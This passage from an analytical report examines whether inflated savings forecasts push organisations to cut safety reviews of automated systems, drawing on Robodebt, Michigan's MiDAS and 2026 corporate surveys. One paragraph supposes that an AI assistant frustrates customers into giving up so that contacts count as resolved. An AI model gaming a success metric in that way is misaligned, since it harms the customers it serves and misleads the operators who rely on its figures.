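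In late 2024 some 20,000 British civil servants tried Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant built into the company's office software, for three months. They estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 6% of a working day, according to the Government Digital Service. The Department for Business and Trade looked more closely at its own trial, which had 1,000 licences and ran over roughly the same months. Staff wrote emails and summarised documents faster, but data analysis took them longer and came out worse, and they produced presentations faster but at lower quality. Most of them liked the tool, but the department found no evidence that the time they saved had made them more productive.

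The time that one employee saves with AI sometimes becomes work for another. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites figures from Faros AI, a company that records how software teams work. By May 2026 its data covered 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Developers were still producing more with AI, but the time they spent reviewing each other's changes, the bugs per developer and the incidents per change had all grown several times faster than output.

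Code review before release is a safety review because a reviewer can refuse a change. A manager who forecasts savings from faster coding but leaves out the extra hours of review will overstate those savings. The manager may then see the reviewers as the obstacle, since their queue grows as developers speed up. Faros measured longer reviews and more incidents, but the idea that managers respond by cutting reviews is an inference. The figures also don't show whether AI caused the bugs or whether teams in a hurry both used more AI and made more mistakes.

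### Which forecasts missed, and by how much

Most short-term forecasts of savings have proved too high, including the 2025 predictions of job cuts, the programmers' and economists' forecasts for METR's trial, and probably two-thirds of the business cases in the HFS survey. Most AI projects in Deloitte's survey took at least twice as long to pay off as companies usually expect from new technology.

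It is much less clear how far off the forecasts were in money. An inflated forecast began to cut into Pellworth's review only at about 1.8 times the true benefit. HFS counted the programmes that missed without reporting by how much, so one that saved 10% less than forecast and one that saved nothing would both count as misses. McKinsey's 32% and 14% are shares of organisations, so the factor of 2.3 between them can't be used in Pellworth's calculation.

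METR's first trial is the extreme case because AI slowed the work down. When that happens, a month's delay in adopting it costs nothing, so any positive forecast makes review look more expensive than it is. Better tools made the original forecast of 24% much less wrong in less than a year. For the returning programmers in the second trial, it would have been only 1.3 times the measured saving, an error too small to change Pellworth's decision.

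Goldman's and McKinsey's 2023 forecasts have not yet been tested, nor has the executives' forecast of a 1.4% productivity gain over three years. McKinsey could survey the same people again in mid-2027 to check whether the 39% who expect AI to reduce their workforce were right.

Acemoglu's estimate of 0.66% may prove too low. The executives estimated that their firms gained nearly half of that in three years, mostly with weaker tools than companies have now, though their measure is looser than his. Forecasts that rely on the trials of early 2025 could also be too low, because the tools have improved since then. A company that planned for 2027 on the assumption that AI slows experienced programmers down would probably underestimate its savings, and therefore how much money it loses each month that a useful system waits for review.

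## Two government systems launched on promised savings

Surveys rarely show a savings forecast and a skipped check in the same decision, but public inquiries sometimes do, because they can demand old emails and question the people who wrote them. In 2022 Australia set up a Royal Commission, its most powerful kind of inquiry, into Robodebt, an automated scheme that had demanded money from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients, many of whom owed nothing. The commission published its findings in the *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). The record is thinner for Michigan's MiDAS, which wrongly accused thousands of unemployed people of fraud. Both systems applied rules written by people rather than machine learning.

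### How averaging created debts

Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Recipients report their earnings to the government, and employers separately report each worker's pay to the tax office, often as one figure for the whole year. Before 2015 the Department of Human Services, which ran the payments, compared the two sets of reports and had staff examine about 20,000 of the most suspicious mismatches a year. An officer would check the file, contact the recipient and, if necessary, ask the employer for detailed pay records.

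Robodebt replaced most of this work with simple division, according to the Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in Barnold Law's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). The department told the recipient to explain the mismatch online. If she didn't reply or couldn't explain it, the system divided the employer's figure evenly among the fortnights it covered and recalculated her benefit from the result.

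Suppose a student earns $1,500 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. Her employer reports $19,500 for the year, which the system averages to $750 a fortnight. If her benefit should fall by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $150 a fortnight, the system calculates that she was overpaid $300 in each of the 13 fortnights, or $3,900 in total. A 10% penalty brings the demand to $4,290, though she owes nothing. Even if she logs on and truthfully confirms the $19,500, the system will average it without warning her on the screen.

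Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same every fortnight, but most recipients had irregular earnings. The department had occasionally used averaging before, usually with the recipient's agreement. To disprove a debt, recipients might need payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months.

### The savings in the budget

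In May 2015 the government included Robodebt in a budget package that it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly from Robodebt. The proposal Cabinet saw forecast gross savings of A$1.1 billion from 866,857 reviews, or about A$1,270 each.

Those reviews covered the mismatches that the department had found in three years of records. In counting on them for savings, the department overlooked that a mismatch does not prove an overpayment, and that staff had already examined the 20,000 or so most suspicious mismatches from each year. Those had probably yielded most of the money. The department was therefore forecasting large savings from cases it had previously thought less worth pursuing.

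The government later extended the scheme to five more years of records, and the savings it had budgeted for 2014–15 to 2021–22 reached $4.772 billion. The scheme saved an estimated $406 million, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Running it, suspending it and winding it up cost $971 million, so the government lost about $565 million. Savings fell 91% short of the budget, and the benefit-cost ratio was 0.42.

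Part of this shortfall arose because the scheme was illegal. In 2019 the government settled a court case in which the Federal Court declared that averaged income could not prove a debt. The government then refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling $1.751 billion. If averaging had been lawful and the government had collected all of this money, it would have saved about $2.9 billion, and the forecast would still have been 1.6 times too high, roughly the same error as Larkfield's. This estimate is rough because the debts written off may include some of the refunded money, which would lower the total, while a lawful scheme would have gone on raising debts after 2019.

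The Royal Commission also found that the forecast was too high for reasons unrelated to the law. The department had overestimated both the number of debts and their average size. It had also assumed that recipients would use a website instead of talking to staff, but the online system failed so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary workers to answer enquiries.

Other figures measure different things. In the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*, the prime minister spoke of $1.76 billion in debts raised against 526,000 people, while Bill Shorten, the minister for government services, referred to 433,000 people identified in the Federal Court. Shorten also said the government had paid $112 million in interest to the people affected. The Royal Commission reported in July 2023, so its cost figures exclude any compensation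 agreed since then.

### What the lawyers advised and what Cabinet read

The idea came from a Human Services branch under pressure to carry out more reviews. In June 2014 its staff wrote that the law was no obstacle, citing a section of the Social Security Act that allows averaging only in specific circumstances. The Royal Commission called this a complete misunderstanding, but found no evidence that the two officials most closely involved, who were not lawyers, knew at the time that their plan was unlawful.

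In late 2014, lawyers at Social Services, the separate department responsible for welfare law, advised that a debt calculated by averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. Human Services also found in its own analysis that just over 95% of the debts it calculated by averaging differed from the amounts staff worked out by hand. The figure doesn't show how large the differences were, but it gave the department good reason to stop and check whether the method was accurate.

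The two departments met in January 2015, and four days later a Social Services official strongly advised against the proposal. Human Services responded by removing the words "smoothing" and "averaging" from its brief. The version that Scott Morrison, then minister for social services, signed on 20 February mentioned that the law would have to change but did not make clear that averaging was the reason. By 3 March, the Cabinet proposal stated that no legislation was necessary.

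Cabinet's expenditure committee approved the proposal on 25 March, as one of 51 budget proposals from the social services ministry, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). The document stated that the method of assessing income would not change. The Royal Commission concluded that this was likely to mislead ministers, and that Morrison should have asked why new legislation was no longer needed.

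Lawyers reviewed Robodebt before it launched and objected, but their objection never reached the committee that could have stopped it. Human Services had no legal advice of its own on averaging until January 2017, four months after the full online launch.

The cost of delay does not explain this well. Social Services did not ask an outside law firm until July 2018, and a draft answer arrived in about five weeks. At the forecast savings of about $28 million a month, a five-week wait in early 2015 would have appeared to cost about $32 million, even if officials had wrongly counted all postponed savings as lost. The scheme's net loss was almost 18 times that amount.

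The officials had more to fear from a review's findings than from the delay. A lawful version of Robodebt would have needed Parliament to retrospectively change the rules for benefits people had already received, which would certainly have met opposition. Without averaging, the government could not achieve the savings in the proposal. Pellworth's calculation assumes that a review means losing a few months of returns, but an honest review of Robodebt threatened the entire forecast. An inflated forecast makes that loss look larger, just as it does the loss from delay, though the real savings would also have been at risk.

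### From pilot to full launch

Once the savings were in the budget, the scheme was due to start on 1 July 2015. Human Services ran a pilot on 2,600 people in May and June. About 60% did not respond, a far higher share than the budget had assumed. Officials drafted a brief on the results for Kathryn Campbell, who headed the department, but never sent it. The Royal Commission could not tell whether she had heard the results in person or staff were afraid to deliver bad news.

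Robodebt's pilot had a poor response rate, which would normally count against a system. But because the scheme raised debts against people who did not reply, the poor response made the savings look more secure. Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission, suggested to Jayson Ryman, one of the officials who designed the scheme, that the department went ahead because so many people would not reply. The Canberra Times reports in *Robodebt rolled out despite pilot problems* that Ryman denied wanting this and said the department had hoped people would engage.

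The online system launched fully in September 2016 without a proper evaluation of the pilot. Nobody had tested the screens on users, which the department had scheduled for 2017. The last stage of the limited release had involved about 1,000 people. The department then began sending 20,000 letters a week, equal to the number of files its staff used to review in a year. By late January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system.

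Officials told the Royal Commission that the timetable had been tight, but that this was normal for new policies. The Commission accepted this but still found the period too short for a measure of this size. It also found that officials had put the proposal forward before its designers thought it was ready. Once the system was running, the focus on savings and fulfilling promises meant it was "never an option to stop".

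In December 2016, while newspapers were reporting many false debts, the government announced the last extension of the scheme. This looks like escalation of commitment, though ministers also needed the scheme's savings for their plan to balance the budget. The Royal Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after being pursued for debts under the scheme, and was confident there had been other such deaths.

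### Which decisions the savings explain

The promised savings explain some of the decisions behind Robodebt much better than others.

| Decision | Did the promised savings drive it? | Other causes |
|---|---|---|
| Putting the scheme in the 2015 budget | Yes, they were a fundamental driver | The minister's wish to look tough on welfare |
| Taking staff out of the process | Yes, the savings depended on it | Heavy workloads |
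| Leaving averaging out of the Cabinet proposal | Partly | Loyalty to the minister's wishes, poor relations between departments |
| Launching online without evaluating the pilot | Largely, as they were already in the budget | Reluctance to report bad news |
| Criticising complainants in the press | Hardly | Hostility to welfare recipients, fear of embarrassment |
| Misleading the Ombudsman | Hardly | Fear of exposure |

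The third row matters most for the claim that commitment to a forecast weakens review. Officials removed averaging from the documents between January and March 2015, before anyone had committed to the forecast. The savings did not enter the budget until May. Commitment therefore can't explain why the legal objection disappeared. It better explains the later decisions, especially the launch without an evaluation.

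However, the pressure to find savings came before the forecast. Scott Britton, a former manager at Human Services, told the Royal Commission that the idea came from this pressure and overwhelming workloads. *How rebuilt institutions can prevent another Robodebt*, from the Australian National University, argues that the department had no other way to find the savings demanded of it. If so, the same demand could have produced both the inflated forecast and the silence about the law, and a more accurate forecast might not have saved the legal review.

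A lower forecast might still have kept the scheme out of the budget. Finn Pratt, who headed Social Services, testified that choosing among savings proposals involved judging whether the money was "worth the political pain". Ministers accepted the scheme for a forecast $1.1 billion and might have refused it for a tenth as much, but nobody showed them a lower figure.

The desire for savings only partly explains why the government looked for money in welfare. In January 2015 Morrison promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat", although the evidence before the Royal Commission was that welfare fraud was tiny. This suspicion of recipients may also have made the forecast easier to believe, because someone who expects recipients to cheat will readily assume that hundreds of thousands of mismatches are all debts.

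The concealment in 2017 had other motives. When the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined the scheme, Social Services first withheld its 2014 legal advice, then sent it and falsely claimed that Human Services had since changed the process. The Ombudsman reported that the system was accurate, and ministers cited the report for two years. The Royal Commission also concluded that Campbell had stopped consultants from delivering a nearly finished report because its criticisms would damage the department's reputation and her own.

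The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled colleagues in Social Services while the Cabinet submission was being prepared, and the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The Commission found that the other four people referred to it, including Morrison and Campbell, had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

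Robodebt counts against the other two explanations for rushed review, because Human Services had no rival racing to collect the same debts and the legal advice was quick. But the Australian evidence more strongly supports a broader cause than an inflated forecast, namely pressure to find savings.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) began judging unemployment claims in October 2013. FOX 17's *State audit shows UIA computer failures* (2016) reports that it cost US$47 million and that a state document described it as designed to work without human intervention. The University of Michigan (2024) traces the purchase to the recession, when the state's unemployment agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion. The state's Auditor General had also found that the agency might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments and had failed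 to collect fraud penalties for more than three years.

By mid-2015 the system had flagged 53,633 cases of fraud, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The state then checked 22,427 of the findings and concluded that 93% were wrong, though the rate may have been different among the roughly 31,000 it had not yet checked. The Auditor General found that appeals upheld only 8% of fraud findings (Michigan Public, 2016). That figure on its own would probably exaggerate the errors, since innocent people have more reason to appeal. But many of the accused never received a notice and so had little chance to appeal.

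Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records, obtained by the Detroit Free Press, that point to a data-import fault. Because of it, the system often accused people of fraud without the information it needed to judge them. The system ran for nearly two years without active human oversight. It also searched six years of old claims, so a single fault could affect people who had stopped claiming long before.

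A very small review could have exposed the problem. If 93% of findings are wrong and the mistake is visible in the file, an official who checks one finding at random has a 93% chance of catching an error, and checking two raises the chance to 99.5%. These checks would have taken perhaps an afternoon, so even a greatly inflated estimate of the cost of delay could not have justified skipping them.

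There is apparently no public record of a savings forecast for MiDAS, so although the agency plainly hoped to recover money, its expectations can't be compared with what it collected. The money it did collect was probably at least as strong an incentive as any expected savings. Boing Boing (2016), a blog, reports that fines from the false accusations built up in a fund, which the legislature then used to balance the state's budget. By December 2016 the state had refunded $5.4 million to 2,571 people, according to Michigan Public (2017), or about $2,100 each.

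MiDAS therefore can't be used to show that an inflated forecast led an organisation to drop human review, but it illustrates a different danger, in which a system's mistakes make its returns look better. Each false accusation that nobody successfully challenged added to the fines, just as each false Robodebt counted as a saving until the government had to refund it. An ordinary inflated forecast eventually becomes apparent when the expected money doesn't arrive. Because these errors brought money in, managers who looked only at the accounts would have seen no reason to check.

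Companies can face the same problem with AI. If Larkfield counts a contact as resolved whenever the customer stops typing, an assistant that frustrates people into giving up will appear to save money. The company would find the fault only by reading the conversations or asking the customers.

### How far two failures can be generalised

Because both systems followed written rules, their faults were unusually easy to find. A lawyer could judge averaging from a one-paragraph description, and staff could check its results by hand. An AI assistant has no complete set of rules that Larkfield's testers could read to find its mistakes, so skipping the tests could leave more faults undiscovered. In Australia, the temptation to skip tests came from savings that required taking staff out of the process, so it need not depend on the technology.

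Both systems also dealt with welfare recipients, who had no other provider, and both governments could take money from them before they had proved their innocence. Companies usually have less power over the people their systems affect. A customer whom Larkfield treats badly may switch to a rival, and Larkfield will then lose the income. An insurer such as Pellworth comes closer to a government's power when it settles a claim.

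Both cases show that officials under pressure to save money can set aside a legal warning or remove human checks. The Australian evidence includes emails written at the time as well as later testimony from people with an interest in blaming the pressure. Both cases are famous because they failed, so, like Vaughan's history of NASA, they can't show how often officials do this.

The 2015 budget could provide a fairer test because the social services ministry sent the expenditure committee 51 proposals in the same round, under the same government. Someone with access to the files could check whether legal warnings were missing more often from the proposals that promised the most money. The Royal Commission did not make that comparison because its task was to investigate Robodebt.

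## How often companies bypass AI review

Surveys can be used to try to estimate how often organisations skip checks, which inquiries into famous failures can't show. In 2026 several consultancies and technology companies asked executives how their organisations approve AI. Nearly all of these firms sell products or services meant to help with that process.

### The survey that counted bypasses

The most relevant survey, which the accounting and consulting firm EY (2026) published on 15 September, covered 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies worth more than $1 billion. According to a consultant's summary of the results, *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026), 98% said their company had a formal AI governance policy and 36% said it had suffered an AI incident with material negative effects. About 47% said their company had bypassed governance at some point to meet a deployment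 deadline.

The 98% makes the 47% more meaningful, because a company with no rules on AI can't break them. But "governance" covers more than safety review. A respondent might have said yes because a team skipped the budget committee, or because an executive launched a system over a reviewer's objections, and neither is a launch without a required safety check.

Like OneTrust's 96%, the 47% is a share of companies, not projects. If every company had run 30 AI projects, a chance of about 2% that each project bypassed review would produce it. The chance would have to be about 12% with five projects each, or about 0.6% with 100. Projects could therefore bypass review fairly often or quite rarely.

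Other uncertainties are smaller. With 202 respondents, chance could move the figure by seven points either way. It is also unclear from Neely's wording whether the 47% refers to all the companies or only to the 91% that were piloting or deploying AI agents. If it refers only to the 91%, the share of all the companies would be about 43%. The true figure could be higher, because respondents can report only the bypasses they know about, and 26% said their company could not detect unauthorised agents in its systems.

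Neely and the trade press describe the motive for bypassing review differently. Gonzalez (2026), in *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance*, describes it as deploying AI faster and does not mention a deadline. A deadline is a commitment, but a company can want to move quickly without any commitment or forecast.

It would help to know whether the 47% and the 36% were mostly the same companies. If bypassing governance made no difference, incidents would be equally common among companies that did and didn't bypass it. Neely doesn't report this comparison, though EY could make it from the answers it already has.

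EY benefits from a finding that companies have policies but don't follow them, because it sells assurance, the checking of other companies' systems and accounts. *AI governance has entered its next phase* (Jackson and McLain, 2026), which presents the survey, appeared among the firm's articles on assurance, and McLain leads on AI in its technology-risk work. The finding may still be true, since executives at large public companies have little reason to invent embarrassing answers.

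### Speed against exhaustive vetting

Six months earlier, EY had published *autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026), which reports a survey of 500 leaders in the US technology industry, all at director level or above in organisations with at least 5,000 employees. Of these leaders, 85% said their organisation prioritised speed to market and managed regulatory and ethical risks as the technology evolved. The other 15% said theirs prioritised "exhaustive pre-launch vetting and total regulatory alignment".

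Those words make the second answer hard to choose. Larkfield requires four reviews before launch but would still have to pick the first answer, because four reviews are not exhaustive and few companies would claim total alignment. The 85% therefore includes careful companies as well as reckless ones.

A differently worded survey gave a very different impression. The research firm Vanson Bourne questioned 3,600 decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, apparently for the IT consultancy Avanade, whose chief executive commented on the results. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 45% put strong governance, access controls and responsible use among their highest priorities, while 26% named deploying AI as quickly as possible. The respondents were managers in many industries, so some of the difference may be real, but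 they could also choose governance without promising perfection.

EY's other headline figure from March is that 52% of department-level AI projects run without formal approval or oversight. It is the only one of these figures that describes projects, but it relies on executives' estimates of projects that, by definition, did not come to them for approval. It also covers everything from a team trying out a summarising tool to a system that prices customers' contracts. A project bypassed review only if the company's rules required approval for that kind of project.

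The March survey also asked who could stop a project. Half of the respondents said their AI governance or ethics leaders had full independent authority to halt a high-priority or revenue-generating project that failed safety and ethical standards. Another 42% said the board or chief executive had to intervene or approve. At those companies, reviewers who want to stop a project have to persuade the people most likely to have promised its revenue.

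### Pressure to approve

TrendAI, Trend Micro's AI security business, surveyed 3,700 business and IT decision-makers, and 67% had felt pressured to approve AI despite security concerns, according to Trend Micro's *Organizations Overlook AI Risk as Governance Fails to Keep Up* (2026). The survey asked about pressure rather than bypasses. One in seven described the concerns as "extreme" but overridden to keep pace with competitors and internal demand. That is about 530 people if the share is of all respondents, or about 350 if it is of those who felt pressured.

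Some of the 67% who felt pressure may still have refused, so the figure doesn't measure approvals or skipped reviews. The smaller group is more worrying, but in those cases somebody had noticed the danger before someone else overrode them, which suggests that some check had taken place. At Larkfield, such an override would not count as a bypass, because the rules allow the chief operating officer to accept a risk in writing.

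Many of Trend Micro's respondents may not have had any rules to bypass. Only 38% had a comprehensive AI policy, compared with the 98% who had a formal policy in EY's September survey. The gap is partly because "comprehensive" is a stricter standard than "formal", and EY surveyed only large American public companies. Trend Micro sells AI security, so it benefits if executives believe that other companies are knowingly approving unsafe systems.

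IBM (2026) and the research firm Oxford Economics surveyed 2,000 senior technology executives in 33 countries and regions between January and April. Of these, 80% said their chief executive had given them a mandate to transform the business with AI, and 77% said adoption was outpacing their ability to govern it. Such a mandate doesn't require anyone to cut a review. For example, Larkfield's chief executive could order an AI assistant and still insist on all four checks.

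The 77% is close to the 78% of EY's March respondents who said much the same about business risks, and 57% of Trend Micro's respondents said AI was advancing faster than they could secure it. These answers don't show how often companies bypass review, because an executive could agree with all three statements whether reviewers insist on seeing every project, and have a six-month queue as a result, or staff ignore the reviewers completely.

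The IBM Institute for Business Value's *Redefining the tech leader's mandate* (2026), the full report on the survey, adds that more than two-thirds of the executives said business units bypass IT to adopt AI. A sales team that bypasses IT by buying a chatbot directly from a vendor may still have sent the contract to the lawyers and the data to the privacy officer. IBM also advises companies to build controls into their software instead of relying on committees, and it sells AI systems and consulting for doing so.

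### Deadlines, mandates, rivals and internal demand

The surveys offer four reasons for the pressure, and each could arise with or without an inflated forecast.

Evidence about deadlines is the most relevant to the claim. Apart from EY's 47%, the best is a Harris Poll of 600 chief information officers for Dataiku, which sells software for building and managing AI. According to CIO Dive, 71% said their AI budget was likely to be cut or frozen if they missed their targets by the middle of 2026. An officer facing that cut has a strong reason to launch in June instead of September, but the poll did not measure whether the targets were realistic. In the same poll, 85% said that gaps in tracing or explaining what an AI system does had delayed projects or stopped them from reaching production, so checks sometimes hold up a launch even when the deadline is close.

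BCG (2026) found more patience among senior executives. In its survey of 2,360 executives, 94% of organisations said they would keep investing in AI even if it did not pay off in 2026. Both results can be right, because a company can stay committed to AI while cutting the budget of an officer whose results disappoint. If so, a missed forecast may threaten that officer's position much more than the company's plans, and the officer often decides how long testing lasts.

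AI mandates come from people with their own positions to protect. Nearly three-quarters of the chief executives in BCG's survey said they were the main decision-maker on AI, and half believed their job depended on it. In Dataiku's *Global AI Confessions Report* (2026), 72% of American chief executives said their boards were pressing for measurable results from AI, up from 61% a year earlier. Those boards may be responding to a forecast, or to something they read about a competitor.

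Competitors are the most commonly cited source of pressure. Trend Micro's respondents mentioned them, and 87% of those in the Vanson Bourne survey said AI projects needed faster authorisation to stay competitive. Of that 87%, 91% also wanted a more effective way to approve and control AI, so most people who want faster approval don't appear to want weaker approval. Grant Thornton's *The AI proof gap* (2026), a survey of 950 business leaders, found that competitors' moves were the biggest outside pressure to adopt AI. Three in four boards had approved major AI investments, but 48% had set no expectations for governing them.

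Demand for AI can arise within a company without any push from executives. One middle manager at a Canadian healthcare company told Vanson Bourne's researchers that blocking access to AI didn't work, and admitted uploading company information to an AI app despite understanding the security risk. In the same survey, 31% of respondents reported that unapproved tools were in use.

| Stated reason | Who reports it | How an inflated forecast could contribute |
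|---|---|---|
| Deadlines | Neely on EY's September survey, CIO Dive on Dataiku's poll | Finance sets the launch date to collect savings that don't exist |
| Mandates | IBM, BCG, Dataiku | The chief executive believes an estimate of what AI will earn |
| Rivals | Trend Micro, Pogorelec, Grant Thornton | Managers overestimate what rivals are gaining from AI |
| Internal demand | Trend Micro, IBM Institute for Business Value | A department has already promised the savings, though an employee who wants an easier afternoon has promised nothing |

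The last column is conjecture, because the surveys record only that a deadline existed or that a rival mattered. They do not cover how people chose the deadline or what they thought the rival was earning.

### Forecasts and reviews in the same survey

None of the figures from EY or Trend Micro comes from a question about return forecasts. IBM asked about one kind of forecast and found that cloud costs had exceeded the original projections by an average of 48%. It could therefore check whether the companies with the worst overruns were also those where business units most often bypassed IT. That comparison would still concern the cost of computing, not the savings that make a month of review look expensive. A badly run company might also forecast and review poorly without one causing the other.

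HFS Research asked companies whether their main AI programme had met its business case, and also about governance. According to EconoTimes, 96% of the 502 respondents had significant governance gaps, which leaves about 20 companies without them, too few to compare usefully with the rest. The most common gap, which 55% named, was in overseeing autonomous AI after deployment, which is different from checking it before launch. The Economist Impact survey covered whether returns had beaten the original estimates, and OneTrust's covered whether reviews had slowed projects down, but neither result links inflated estimates to shortened reviews.

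The claim that inflated forecasts lead companies to bypass review is therefore an inference from arithmetic like Pellworth's, experiments about goals and a few cases such as Robodebt. Asking more people the existing survey questions couldn't confirm it, because a company usually has many projects and its answers don't show whether the projects with inflated forecasts were the ones that skipped their checks.

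### A study that would measure the link

A useful study would follow individual projects from approval until a year after launch, at several companies, and record for each one:

- the monthly benefit in the business case on the day of approval, before anyone could revise it
- every budget cut, launch date or public promise that relied on the forecast, with its date
- a risk grade from someone who had not seen the forecast
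- how many weeks of review the company's rules called for, how many took place, and which required reviews never happened
- the length of the review queue and any launches by rivals at the time
- the benefit that the system actually brought

Researchers could then compare projects within the same company. Let W be the weeks of review, A the actual monthly benefit and E the forecast divided by the actual benefit, which for Larkfield is 1.6. A simple model is

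log W = company effect + a × log A + b × log E + effects of risk, queue and rivals

If inflated forecasts shorten review, b should be negative. If b were −0.3, a forecast of twice the true benefit would go with a review about 19% shorter, and Larkfield's error would shorten a ten-week review by a little over a week.

The other coefficient, a, would help to explain the result. If managers believe the business case, a and b should be about equal, because managers see only the forecast (A multiplied by E) and can't tell a large real benefit from an inflated one. If a is negative and b is close to zero, managers are probably discounting the inflated part, perhaps because they wrote the forecast themselves. Running the comparison separately for projects with and without commitments would show whether inflation matters only once someone has relied on the forecast.

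The data could mislead because a short review can itself make a forecast look inflated. A system launched without adequate checks may break down and save less than forecast. Researchers could avoid this problem by using pilot results to estimate a system's actual benefit before review ends. They could then also include systems that reviewers stopped, which never produce a full year of savings.

Optimism about faults could also shorten a review, so researchers should ask the manager, at approval, to estimate the chance of a serious fault. A company might also reasonably shorten a review because delay uses up a model's useful life. IBM's respondents put the average useful life of an AI model at about 14 months, so a three-month delay uses up about a fifth of it if the replacement date is fixed.

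Researchers would need far fewer projects to detect a change in the length of reviews than a change in how often they are bypassed. Suppose 2% of projects with accurate forecasts skip a required check, and 4% of projects with inflated forecasts do. Researchers would need about 2,300 projects, split evenly between the two groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If review lengths have a standard deviation of about six weeks and inflated forecasts shorten reviews by two weeks, about 280 projects would be enough. Ten large companies might be able to supply that many between them.

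Few companies keep the records needed to measure how often they bypass AI review. IBM advises them to record the owner, spending, objective and expected return for each use of AI, but 84% of its respondents had not fully put financial management of AI into practice. US federal agencies may be a better place to start. Under the White House's April 2025 memo, they should already have records of expected savings and any waivers for high-impact systems. Agencies have no commercial rivals, so competition would not explain why they skipped a review, but this also makes it harder to apply the results to companies.

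An experiment would be stronger evidence than these comparisons. For each project, a company could randomly decide whether the person who sets the review's length sees the original forecast or one corrected using the results of similar past projects. If few companies agreed, researchers could give several hundred managers an invented case like Pellworth's, with a forecast saving of either $0.3 million or $1 million a month, and ask how long they would test the system. Managers may be more careful in a hypothetical case than when their own budget is at stake, so a small effect would be hard to interpret, but a large one would be the first direct measurement of how forecasts affect review length.

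## Does keeping review reduce returns, and what eases the pressure?

In recent surveys, companies with stronger controls on AI report better results than those with weaker ones. This appears to contradict the usual assumption of managers who shorten safety reviews, which is that checking costs money. If the controls caused the better results, Pellworth would have had no trade-off to worry about.

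### Better controls and better results

In its survey of 2,000 technology executives, IBM compared organisations that build controls into their AI systems with those that rely on manual governance. The organisations with built-in controls had 25% fewer incidents, 18% higher operating margins and 16 times as many AI agents. IBM counted unintended or harmful agent behaviour as an incident if a person had to correct it. The average respondent reported 54 incidents in a year, so a 25% reduction would be about 13 fewer.

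The difference in margins is too large for AI controls to explain. Suppose a company's operating profit is 10% of its revenue and it spends 4% of revenue on IT. AI took just under 15% of IT budgets in 2025, which for this company is about 0.6% of revenue. A margin 18% higher would be 11.8%, and the extra 1.8% of revenue is three times the company's AI spending. More probably, profitable companies can afford better controls. IBM also sorted the organisations partly by how prepared and efficient they were, which may have produced some of the gap.

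KPMG, another large accounting and consulting firm, surveyed more than 1,750 senior leaders in 20 countries in February 2026. It associated building governance into decisions and daily work with stronger performance. But EconoTimes reports that only 28% tracked operational or revenue outcomes linked to trusted AI, so many of the others may have judged the benefits of governance mostly by impression.

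On 3 December, EY (2026) announced that organisations with connected controls over their AI agents were more likely to report "greater savings". EY and Oxford Economics surveyed 1,754 business and government leaders. According to EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026), 6% of them, or about 105, could monitor most or all of their agents, detect faults and recover from them. Of these, 64% named savings of time or money on particular tasks as a leading benefit, compared with 39% of the rest. These percentages don't measure how much the organisations saved.

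Even with only 105 organisations in the smaller group, chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 25 points, but good management could explain all of it. For example, suppose half of companies are well run, and controls have no effect on savings. If 80% of the well-run companies have controls and 70% save money, compared with 20% and 30% of the others, then 62% of companies with controls would save money, compared with 38% of those without.

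| | Well run | Badly run | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| With controls | 56 of 80 save money | 6 of 20 | 62 of 100 |
| Without controls | 14 of 20 save money | 24 of 80 | 38 of 100 |

A surveyor who looked only at the last column would find savings at 62% of companies with controls and 38% of those without, almost exactly EY's gap. But within each type of company, controls make no difference. The same problem could hide a case where controls reduce savings, because good management might be making up for the loss.

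The EY figures also hint that the savings came from checking less. Of the leaders whose organisations had the full set of controls, 54% were willing to let agents handle financial transactions without a person's prior approval, compared with 33% of the others. A company that can stop an agent quickly may reasonably drop some approvals, which saves staff time. These controls mostly work after launch, so the survey is weak evidence about pre-launch reviews.

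EY's September survey of large public companies comes closer to that question. Neely writes that where organisations put deployments through formal assurance review, 92% found problems and the reviews changed deployment decisions. It is unclear whether the 92% refers to reviews or to the organisations that held them. If it refers to organisations, a company that held ten reviews would have a 92% chance of finding at least one problem even if each review had only a 22% chance of finding one.

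The problems may also have been small. Pellworth's review had a 3% chance of finding a serious fault (a 5% chance that one existed, times a 60% chance of catching it). Unless real AI systems are far more likely to have serious faults than Pellworth's, most of what the reviewers found must have been minor. The reviewed systems were probably also worse than most, since companies are likely to send their most worrying ones for formal review. The finding still counts against the view that review is a formality, though EY sells assurance and so has an interest in that conclusion.

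Review can reduce returns when a company applies it to everything. In an earlier survey, EY (2025) found that nearly 98% of its UK respondents had lost money through unmanaged AI risks, $3.9 million on average. If that loss were spread evenly over 30 projects, each would lose $130,000, and a review that prevented 60% of the loss would save $78,000 per project. Pellworth's three-month review cost $200,000 in staff time alone, so a review like it would cost more than it saved on every project. But a few projects probably cause most of the losses, so a company would do better to give those a long review and the rest a short one.

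Insurers like Pellworth seem to face this conflict. Claims Journal (2026) reports that 44% of insurance executives in Grant Thornton's survey said governance or compliance challenges had contributed to AI projects failing or underperforming. Only 24% were very confident they could pass an independent AI governance review within 90 days, so many of those challenges may have come from weak preparation.

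### A screening tool tested on 106,000 women

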